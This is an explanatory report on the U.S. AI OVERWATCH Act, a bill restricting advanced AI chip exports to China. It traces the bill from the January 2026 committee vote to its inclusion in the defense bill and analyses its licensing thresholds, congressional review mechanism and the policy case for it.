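# What became of the AI OVERWATCH Act after the January 2026 committee vote

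## The bill, the committee vote and the chip sales behind it

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a bill in the U.S. Congress that would restrict sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several other countries, and would give Congress a chance to block some of those sales individually. As of December 8, 2026, it was not law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to fold it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, as Faisal reported, drawing on Bloomberg, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The compromise text of the NDAA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and leaves the bill number blank. Both chambers still had to pass the NDAA, and President Donald Trump still had to sign it.

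- December 18, 2025: The bill enters the House as H.R. 6875, according to FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site.
- January 21, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it 42–2, as told in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.
- April 30, 2026: Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduces a Senate version, S. 4456, with the endorsement of the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).
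- July 14, 2026: Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), announces that the Senate's defense bill includes the measure.
- July 22, 2026: The House passes its own defense bill 216–212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).
- November 12, 2026: House Speaker Mike Johnson sees growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).
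- December 3, 2026: Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backs the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).
- December 8, 2026: The compromise text of the defense bill bears this date.

### Export licenses and the measure of a chip

An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. A sale that requires a license can still go ahead, depending largely on the standard BIS uses to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial," the exporter should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review," BIS weighs each application on its facts, and the exporter has a real chance of approval.

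BIS decides which chips need a license by ranking their computing power, which it measures mainly by total processing performance. This is the highest number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The multiplication adjusts for chips performing more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so without the adjustment a manufacturer could make the same chip look weak or strong by choosing which figure to report.

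Take the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia's specifications give a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips over zeros and doubles the headline speed. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. The sum is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that came after the H200. Its peak on 8-bit numbers, again without sparsity, is about 4,500 trillion operations per second:

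4,500 × 8 = 36,000

By this measure, one B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H200s. Regulators also look at memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, because a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. They look at performance density too, which is processing performance divided by chip area, because a buyer could otherwise build a powerful system from many small chips that each score low.

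Governments care about these chips because AI developers need them both to train a model, by running enormous amounts of data through it, and to operate it for users. American companies design the best chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. China's chipmakers lag in design, but Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), an analysis of the bill for the legal publication Lawfare, that their larger problem is producing as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, regards that shortage as the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

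### The H200 decision of December 2025

From Trump's first term through Joe Biden's presidency, American policy was to keep the strongest chips out of China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall under the limits. Its score on the BIS measure is about 2,400, half the main limit of 4,800 that BIS set in 2023. Trump's second administration inherited a debate over whether to ban the H20 too. It announced a ban in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July and allowed the sales.

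In December 2025 the administration went further and said it would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X, a comparable chip from its American rival AMD. Trump wrote on social media that 25% would go to the United States. The earlier dispute had concerned the H20, which Nvidia built to comply with the export rules. The H200 scores six to seven times as high, and the rules had kept it from China for as long as it had existed. Khawam also sees a break with the past in how the administration bargained, because earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security controls in trade talks, while this one treated them as an instrument of trade policy. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the sales by arguing that Washington keeps leverage if Chinese AI runs on American hardware.

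After the H20 came back on the market, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. When Washington approved the H200, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders. They later granted some of those companies conditional approvals, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips alongside the imports. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the reluctance almost certainly a negotiating tactic, which fits with the companies' stated demand for millions of chips. Strict American licensing terms had also held up shipments by early March 2026, so most of the sales that had alarmed Congress in January had not yet happened.

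### The January rule

BIS implemented the decision in January 2026 with a final rule that moved the H200 and the MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule applies to any chip with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 scores 36,000, so the rule did not change how Blackwell chips were treated.

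To get a license, an exporter must certify that its Chinese customer has sound "know your customer" procedures, meaning that the customer checks who is really using the chips and keeps the Chinese military from using them. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips and confirm their performance before they are shipped to China. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed 50% of that chip's sales in the United States.

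The cap still allows Nvidia to sell a large number of chips to China. Khawam puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, and judges that enough to train models as good as the leading American ones or better. Together, those chips would have about the same processing performance as 400,000 B200s. A buyer who can't get Blackwell chips could therefore still assemble a very large amount of computing power, though it would need more electricity and floor space. The ceiling also rises as American companies buy more H200s.

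The 25% payment is a tariff on covered chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the Treasury can collect the duty when they enter the United States on their way to the Chinese buyer. Critics have questioned whether this is legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and a duty that applies only to chips in transit to a foreign customer looks much like an export tax.

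Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions, telling Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, doubted that the certifications could be verified, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China and the likeliest buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, as a Chinese military company. McGuire went further, arguing that no policy could permit such sales and also protect national security, and that a complete ban was therefore the only sensible course. The laboratory test and the volume cap are the easiest of the rule's conditions to check because both concern things that happen in the United States, but neither affects who uses a chip after it arrives in China.

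### The markup of January 21

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced his bill before the rule came out. By the time the committee took it up on January 21, 2026, the bill had become Congress's response to the rule. It is modeled on arms sales law, which since 1976 has given Congress the right to review major weapons sales to foreign governments. Mast wanted to treat advanced chips the same way. He told the committee that if the chips were only good for video games, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could sell as many as he liked to anyone, and Congress would have no business interfering.

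A markup is a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. Mast opened this one with a substitute amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text, and the committee adopted it without objection. The amended version, referred to below as the January bill, sorts chips into two groups by power. Chips in the H200's class would need a license, which Congress would have 30 days to try to block. BIS would have to refuse any license to export more powerful chips, including Blackwell, to China or another "country of concern", a category that also includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

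The ban on the stronger chips was part of a bargain between the parties. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* described it as a two-year ban on Blackwell sales, and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, said it would stop them for at least two years. In Khawam's reading of the text, which explains the figure, the duty to refuse has no waiver or expiry date, but the thresholds that define the banned chips are fixed only for at least 24 months after the administration sends Congress a required AI strategy. The executive branch could then raise them through a set procedure. The substitute also let the administration add countries to the list, a change Mast said he had made with the administration's technical help.

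Meeks praised the compromise but said he would have preferred to prohibit H200 sales outright. He had introduced a bill to do so in December, but the committee had not taken it up. He supported Mast's version because it would at least delay the sales and let Congress examine them.

Only one amendment divided the committee. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, that the H200 is an important chip and that selling it to China endangers national security. Mast objected that this disregarded the security conditions the bill placed on sales, and the committee rejected the amendment along party lines. Because the amendment would not have changed how the bill worked, the vote is a fair guide to how far the parties agreed. Republicans on the committee were willing to put the president's H200 policy under supervision but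 not to declare it a mistake.

The committee then approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Sacks had come out against it on social media the week before, so members knew that voting for it would displease the White House. Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted no, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present", which counts on neither side, because he thought the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator, a job he believed it does badly. He also worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up chip production. He suggested moving the review to the start and hoped the committee would revise the bill with the administration.

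Such a large majority was possible partly because Republicans could vote for the bill to support the president's conditions on chip sales, while Democrats could vote for it to restrict the sales themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement that day, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), presented the bill as complementing the January rule by writing the rule's security requirements into statute. But the bill would also cancel every license already issued for covered chips to countries of concern, including any granted under that rule, and freeze new ones until after the strategy reached Congress. All 15 cosponsors at the time of the markup were Republicans, among them the chairs of the House Intelligence Committee and the House select committee on China. Meeks and two other Democrats, Brad Sherman and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, later added their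 names, according to FastDemocracy's list of cosponsors.

Committee approval makes a bill ready for a vote of the full House, but it has no legal force, so BIS could keep reviewing H200 license applications as it had before the committee vote. Approval also does not guarantee a House vote, and many bills that clear their committees by wide margins go no further. The majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and Axios noted that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader whose decision was key, had taken no position on this one.

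### Alone or inside the defense bill

A standalone bill needs a majority in the House and then has to pass the Senate, where a minority can usually hold it up unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers have to pass identical text. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It would be hard to get a bill the White House disliked through these steps in a Congress controlled by the president's party.

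The other way is to attach the bill to the NDAA. Each chamber writes its own version of the defense bill, negotiators from both agree on a compromise, and the two chambers vote on the whole package. Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, counted 65 consecutive years in which the NDAA had won approval, so a measure in the final package is likely to pass with it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that most of the federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had passed as part of the annual defense bill. The president can still veto the package, but only by giving up everything else in it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted more money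 for defense and for the war with Iran, and so would have to sign almost anything that came with it.

The weak point of this route is the negotiation over the compromise, where a few leaders can remove a provision without a public vote. Supporters of chip controls had lost a provision this way only weeks before the markup. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which had backers in both parties and would have made American chipmakers offer their products to customers at home before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and the negotiators left it out of the final defense bill for fiscal 2026. They kept new restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, 2025, the same day Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act.

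## How the January bill would let Congress block a chip sale

Under the January bill, an H200 sale to China could go ahead after 30 days unless Congress passed a law blocking it. BIS would have to refuse every license for stronger chips. A president who favors chip sales could therefore defeat most attempts to block an H200 order, but would find it much harder to get around the ban on stronger chips.

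Mast offered the scheme again in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill. The House Rules Committee posted the text as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It matches Khawam's account of the January version on every point that account covers, so the exact figures and wording below come from it. Smaller details may have changed between January and June.

### The chips and the buyers

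The bill applies to chips that companies design or market for data centers, so it leaves out graphics cards for gaming. A data-center chip is a "covered integrated circuit" if it meets any one of these tests:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2;
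- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, a connection to other chips that carries at least 1,100, or a combined figure of at least 1,700.

The bandwidth test matters most for the H20. That chip scores 2,368 on processing performance, just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is also below the limit. But its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bandwidth limit. This result is consistent with Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), which described the original version of the bill as covering every chip at or above the H20's level.

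A covered chip is also a "restricted integrated circuit", which BIS may not license at all, if its total processing performance is 21,000 or more. The January rule stops at the same figure. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so both the rule and the bill draw their line just above the strongest chip that the administration had agreed to sell. A density of 21 or more also makes a chip restricted, provided its processing performance is at least 1,600. The H200 has a chip area of 814 square millimeters and stays under that limit too:

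15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026 face a much lower threshold for restriction. They are restricted if they meet any of the three processing tests for covered chips. Khawam explains this as a guard against more chips designed, like the H20, to fall just under the limits. BIS would have to refuse a new chip with a score of 10,000 but could still license the older H200, which scores 15,832. The rule for new chips also leaves out memory bandwidth, so a new chip built like the H20, with modest processing performance and fast memory, would be covered but not restricted, and Nvidia could still apply to sell it.

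Mast's original text, H.R. 6875 as introduced in December 2025, had no restricted group, so every covered chip, including Blackwell, would have gone through the same review. It also listed Venezuela among the countries of concern. The revised version no longer names Venezuela but lets the secretary of state add countries from Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo.

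The licensing requirement would depend on the buyer as well as the chips' destination. It would cover any buyer that is located in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. A Chinese company could not avoid the bill by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary. It could still rent time on chips that a non-Chinese company owns and runs in Singapore, because the requirement covers transfers of chips, not remote use.

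### What Commerce would have to certify

BIS could not meet the requirement with a general license, which is a blanket permission for a whole class of sales. It would have to handle each application separately. At least 30 days before approving one, it would have to send the application and the proposed license to two committees: House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which oversees export controls in that chamber. The papers would identify the chips, the quantity, the final user and every condition on the license. BIS, working with the other departments that review exports, would also have to certify that:

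- the license has verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly;
- the sale will not harm the American defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and parts such as high-bandwidth memory to American customers;
- the sale will not harm American technology leadership or the country's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
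- the sale will not harm national security.

The committees would also receive the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The director of national intelligence could add a separate assessment.

Read literally, the certification about the buyer would rule out some of the most likely customers. The revised wording requires BIS to certify that the U.S. government "has no information indicating" that the buyer supports the Chinese military or intelligence services. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement, Mast named Alibaba and Tencent as the companies Nvidia wanted to supply. The Defense Department already lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so BIS could hardly certify a sale to Tencent without contradicting the department. BIS would also have to explain how the license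 conditions deal with any law, such as China's, that obliges companies to assist their country's security services.

The certification about computing power is harder to interpret. Any chip that goes to China adds to China's total, so it could be read strictly to mean that every sale narrows the American lead, but a looser reading could treat any single order as too small to make a measurable difference. The bill doesn't specify which reading applies, so BIS would decide.

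Mast's revision relaxed the certification about supply. The original version required BIS to certify that the supply of major components met all American demand, which it could not honestly have done during a shortage. The revised version requires it to certify only that the sale would not harm supply.

A doubtful certification would be hard to challenge in court. The bill would add its provisions to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. That would leave Congress as the main judge of whether BIS had told the truth.

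### One order for 10,000 H200s

Suppose an American exporter has a license to sell 10,000 H200s to River Cloud, an invented Chinese cloud company. If the bill became law on February 1, 2027, the license would end that day. The bill makes no exception for orders already paid for or partly shipped.

Applying again would not help at first. BIS would have to refuse every application within one business day until 14 days after Congress received the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China that the commerce secretary would write with other departments. The strategy would have to compare American and Chinese chip production and determine whether China would slow the development of its own chips if it could buy American ones, as Sacks assumes when he defends the sales. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to sell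 chips would have good reason to finish it quickly.

Suppose the strategy reaches Congress on March 1. The order could then proceed as follows:

- March 16: The freeze has ended, and the exporter files a new application. BIS reviews it with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The January rule's laboratory test and volume cap still apply, because the bill does not repeal them.
- June 1: BIS decides to approve the sale and sends its certifications to the two committees.
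- June 1 to June 30: Congress can enact a joint resolution of disapproval.
- July 1: If Congress has not done so, BIS can issue the license and the exporter can ship the chips.

BIS could also turn down the order on ordinary grounds or decide that it could not make the certifications. In either case, the order would fail and BIS would send nothing to the committees.

If BIS did approve the sale, opponents in Congress would have much less than a month to stop it. The joint resolution must become law before July 1, and once both chambers pass it, the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Congress sent the resolution to the White House on June 17, the president could wait until June 29 to veto it, leaving one day for both chambers to override. So Congress would have about two weeks to introduce the resolution, get it through committee and pass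 it in both chambers. Congress could still pass a law against the sale after July 1, but by then the chips might be in China.

The waiting period doubles to 60 days for applications that reach the committees between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is mostly away for the summer. The June wording is flawed because it extends the wait before BIS can approve the license but leaves the deadline for the joint resolution, set in a separate sentence, at 30 days.

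The bill Mast introduced in December 2025 would have made the deadline easier to meet. In the Senate, it applied the fast-track procedure for arms sales, which limits debate and lets a simple majority bring a resolution to a vote. In the House, it gave priority to a resolution the committee had approved. The June amendment has neither provision, and Khawam's account of the committee's version mentions no fast track. Without one, House leaders could decline to schedule the resolution, and a minority in the Senate could hold it up. With the president's party in control of both chambers, the resolution might never reach the White House.

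Congress would also have to block each order separately, and there could be many. The River Cloud order would have about as much processing performance as 4,400 B200s, enough for a serious AI data center. Filling the January rule's cap, which Khawam estimates at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, would take about 90 such orders.

### The same order for Blackwell chips

If River Cloud ordered 10,000 B200s instead, BIS would have to deny the license because the B200's score of 36,000 exceeds the limit of 21,000. There would be no certification and no vote in Congress. No promise about how River Cloud would use the chips could change the result, and the president could not waive the ban, even in an emergency.

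Arms sales law is more flexible because the president can waive its ban on munitions exports to state sponsors of terrorism after notifying Congress and finding the sale essential to national security. Khawam thinks the chip bill doesn't need a waiver because no plausible emergency would require the United States to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

The ban has no end date, but BIS could not revise the technical limits until 24 months after Congress received the strategy, compared with 18 months in the original version. NTD's *House Committee Advances Bill to Restrict AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) said the ban would last at least two years, and *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, said two years. Both figures reflect the wait before BIS could revise the limits.

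In the River Cloud example, the 24 months would end on March 1, 2029, about six weeks after Trump's term ends. BIS could then raise the limit above the B200's score, but only if doing so would not harm national security. It would have to consult the two committees and send them an updated strategy at least 30 days in advance. It would also need a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments sit. Congress would have no vote. All four departments answer to the president, so these steps would slow a divided administration more than a united one.

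Khawam would prefer to put Blackwell chips through congressional review as well, with no emergency waiver. A ban written into law tends to outlast the reasons for it. Arms sales review has lasted through 50 years of changing threats because it sets a procedure and leaves the outcome open. The counterargument is that review is too weak for the most powerful chips, since Congress can block a sale only by overcoming a veto. That argument is stronger while the White House wants to sell, and the bill was written with such a White House in mind.

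Companies could still export Blackwell chips to other destinations. The bill would create a category of "trusted United States persons", probably large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which could send advanced chips to most countries without the usual licenses. The companies would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and could not send them to Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a U.S. arms embargo. Each company would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards, check its customers, undergo annual audits or attestations, and limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10%. Microsoft could install B200s in its own data center in Norway, for example, but a Norwegian company that wanted to own the same chips would still have to go through normal licensing. Khawam thinks the purpose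 is to get friendly countries to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers reach them. The bill asks BIS to consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries later.

### Why the president keeps a veto

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could not have given itself the power to block H200 sales by a majority vote alone. The case concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration authorities decided to let him remain. The law at the time allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision on its own, and the House canceled his.

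The Court ruled 7–2 that the House's vote was unconstitutional. The vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so the Court treated it as lawmaking, and the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president. By the same reasoning, part of the arms sales law was also invalid. It let Congress stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which goes to the president as a bill does.

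The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same mechanism and has the same weakness. BIS works for the president, so the president would normally support any license that reached the committees and would veto a resolution against it. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators would be enough to uphold the veto and let the sale proceed.

The committee's 42–2 vote does not show that a veto override would succeed, even though it was well above two-thirds. The same Republicans who voted to review H200 sales rejected Amo's statement that such sales endanger national security. To override a veto, many of them would have to accept something close to that statement and oppose a president of their own party.

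Congress could have avoided the problem by requiring its approval for each sale. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had proposed this in the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, which he introduced that August. Under his bill, no advanced AI chip could go to China unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the export. Either chamber could then stop a sale by doing nothing, and the president would have no resolution to veto. In practice this would come close to a ban, since every order would need its own act of Congress.

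### What the record of arms sales suggests

Under arms sales law, the government must notify Congress 30 days before a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale. Congress has sent such resolutions to the president only twice, and he vetoed them both times. In 1986, President Ronald Reagan vetoed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, and then avoided a Senate override by one vote. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

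In 50 years, Congress has never blocked a sale through this review, but the review has affected what is sold. Reagan dropped the Stingers from the Saudi package because he needed the votes. Khawam argues that Congress has most of its influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually gives committee staff 20 to 40 days to review a proposed sale confidentially. They can ask for classified briefings and raise objections, and the chair or senior minority member of a committee can place a "hold" on the sale. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department generally does not send formal notice while a hold is in place. The two sides negotiate, and some sales change or go no further without a vote.

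This arrangement is voluntary, and the chip bill would not create a similar one. Presidents have accepted holds on arms sales to avoid public fights that would embarrass a friendly buyer, and because Congress might otherwise tighten the law. Avoiding embarrassment matters less for chip sales to China, which is a rival. A determined president can also ignore a hold on an arms sale. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel despite a committee hold, and Congress had no remedy except another joint resolution.

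Delay would put some pressure on exporters even without a hold. An extra 30 days matters little when BIS has already spent months on an application, but canceling existing licenses and the freeze that follows would interrupt every sale at once. Chinese buyers could not be sure when or whether their chips would arrive, which would give them another reason to order from Chinese manufacturers. Supporters and critics of the bill would disagree about whether that was a benefit.

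How much the public learned about a sale would depend on what the committees did with the papers. Khawam values arms sales notices partly because they make decisions public, so journalists and voters can respond. But export license applications are confidential under existing law, and the bill does not require BIS or the committees to publish them. The June amendment lets a joint resolution name only the buyer and the type and quantity of chips. A member who wanted the public to know about the River Cloud order could put those facts on record by introducing a resolution, even one with no chance of surviving a veto.

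## The case for the bill

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, that American sales would relieve the shortage, and that the Chinese military would also benefit. They want Congress to put limits into law because a president may approve such sales anyway, for revenue or a better trade deal. Few supporters rely on all of these arguments, and some who voted together in January disagreed about whether Congress should ban H200 sales outright.

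### China's shortage of chips

Much of the best evidence for the shortage comes from Chinese developers. Pottinger (2026) quoted three of them in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week before the markup. They had spoken at a conference four days before he testified. Lin Junyang of Alibaba saw at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent called production capacity the main bottleneck. In April, Caixin reported in *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) that developers and cloud companies were throttling services and raising prices because demand had outrun the supply of chips.

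The bluntest and least secure statement comes from minutes of an investor meeting at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, which Zhang reported on in July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed every difference from American companies in talent, models and applications to computing power. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, noted that Bloomberg had not verified them either. A founder raising money for chips also has a reason to tell investors that he lacks them. The minutes also rate Huawei's newest system as comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell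 systems, with production capacity as its main constraint. That supports the claim that China can't make enough chips, but not the claim that its chips are much worse.

American cloud companies also say they can't get enough chips, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, documented in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Complaints about shortages therefore don't show how far behind China is, so supporters cite production estimates. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans. He found the best American chips about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, twice his main forecast, their total computing power would be about 4% of Nvidia's.

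The quantity estimate is fairly robust, since doubling Huawei's production hardly changes the result. But Pottinger's testimony, FDD Action's appeals to members of Congress and the Senate testimony of David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, all repeat McGuire's figures, so they don't independently confirm them. A separate estimate from the Institute for Progress, which Feith (2026) also cited in *AI and the American Dream*, put Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American production.

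### How much the H200 would add

The effect of H200 sales depends mainly on how many chips Nvidia sells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the most important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand or several million.

The figure supporters quote most often comes from McGuire, who calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. FDD Action used it on the day of the markup, in *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026), and again in April when it endorsed the Senate version, in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). But McGuire made the calculation before the January rule, whose volume cap allows about a third as many chips. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the policy BIS adopted, though a better one to what could happen if BIS dropped the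 cap.

Even if exports stay within the cap, their estimated effects are large. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that about 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. The Institute for Progress considered up to one million chips and estimated that they would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Khawam estimated that nearly 900,000 would provide twice as much. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions about Chinese production. Khawam's ratio implies output equivalent to about 450,000 H200s, compared with about 250,000 for the Institute for Progress. Even by Khawam's lower estimate, the sales would triple the new computing power available to China in 2026.

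These are all estimates of what the rule permits. China would receive that much only if BIS approved licenses up to the cap and Beijing let the chips in. Feith told senators in June that China had received no H200s as of April.

Supporters also have to show that the H200, an older chip, is still powerful enough to matter. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. The institute calculated that a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, at about 50% extra cost. This assumes that both sides train with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, so the extra cost would rise steeply if American developers learned to train that way.

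The change could be large for a single company. IAPS estimated that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, the giant data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. That is 14 times the number of chips in the disputed minutes and almost a third of what the cap allows. DeepSeek would have to outbid Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to get that many.

A further argument concerns American buyers. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. The Institute for Progress estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. On the BIS measure, the computing power lost for each unit gained is:

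(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

So the United States would lose more than China gained, provided memory makers could not increase their output. The institute found much weaker evidence of harm from selling chips that Nvidia already had in stock. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests few Americans were waiting for them. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory in late 2025, so a large part of the capped volume could have gone to China without displacing anything.

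### Links to the Chinese military

Mast made the broadest version of the military argument at the January 14 hearing, where he called DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent direct contractors of the Chinese Communist Party that worked for its military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). A week later he called Alibaba a "Chinese military company," although the Pentagon did not formally add it to its list of such companies until June 8. Baidu was also added in June, Fortune (2026) reported, and Tencent had been listed since 2025.

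The list shows what the U.S. government believes about these companies, but it contains little information about what they do with chips. The Pentagon does not have to present public evidence for a listing, as The Next Web pointed out in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. Tencent has called its inclusion a mistake, and Alibaba said in a statement carried by ForkLog that it is not a military company and takes no part in fusing civilian and military technology.

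*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which were already under export controls, for research that used DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another document, from July 2025, was a request for a server with H20s. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek's model and carry out "intelligent attack."

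These requests show what the PLA wanted, but they don't establish whether it got it. Many of the documents require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. Nvidia's Huang maintains that the Chinese military could not rely on American chips. Sixteen chips is also a small order, and a PLA-backed laboratory could probably find that many even if Congress passed a bill.

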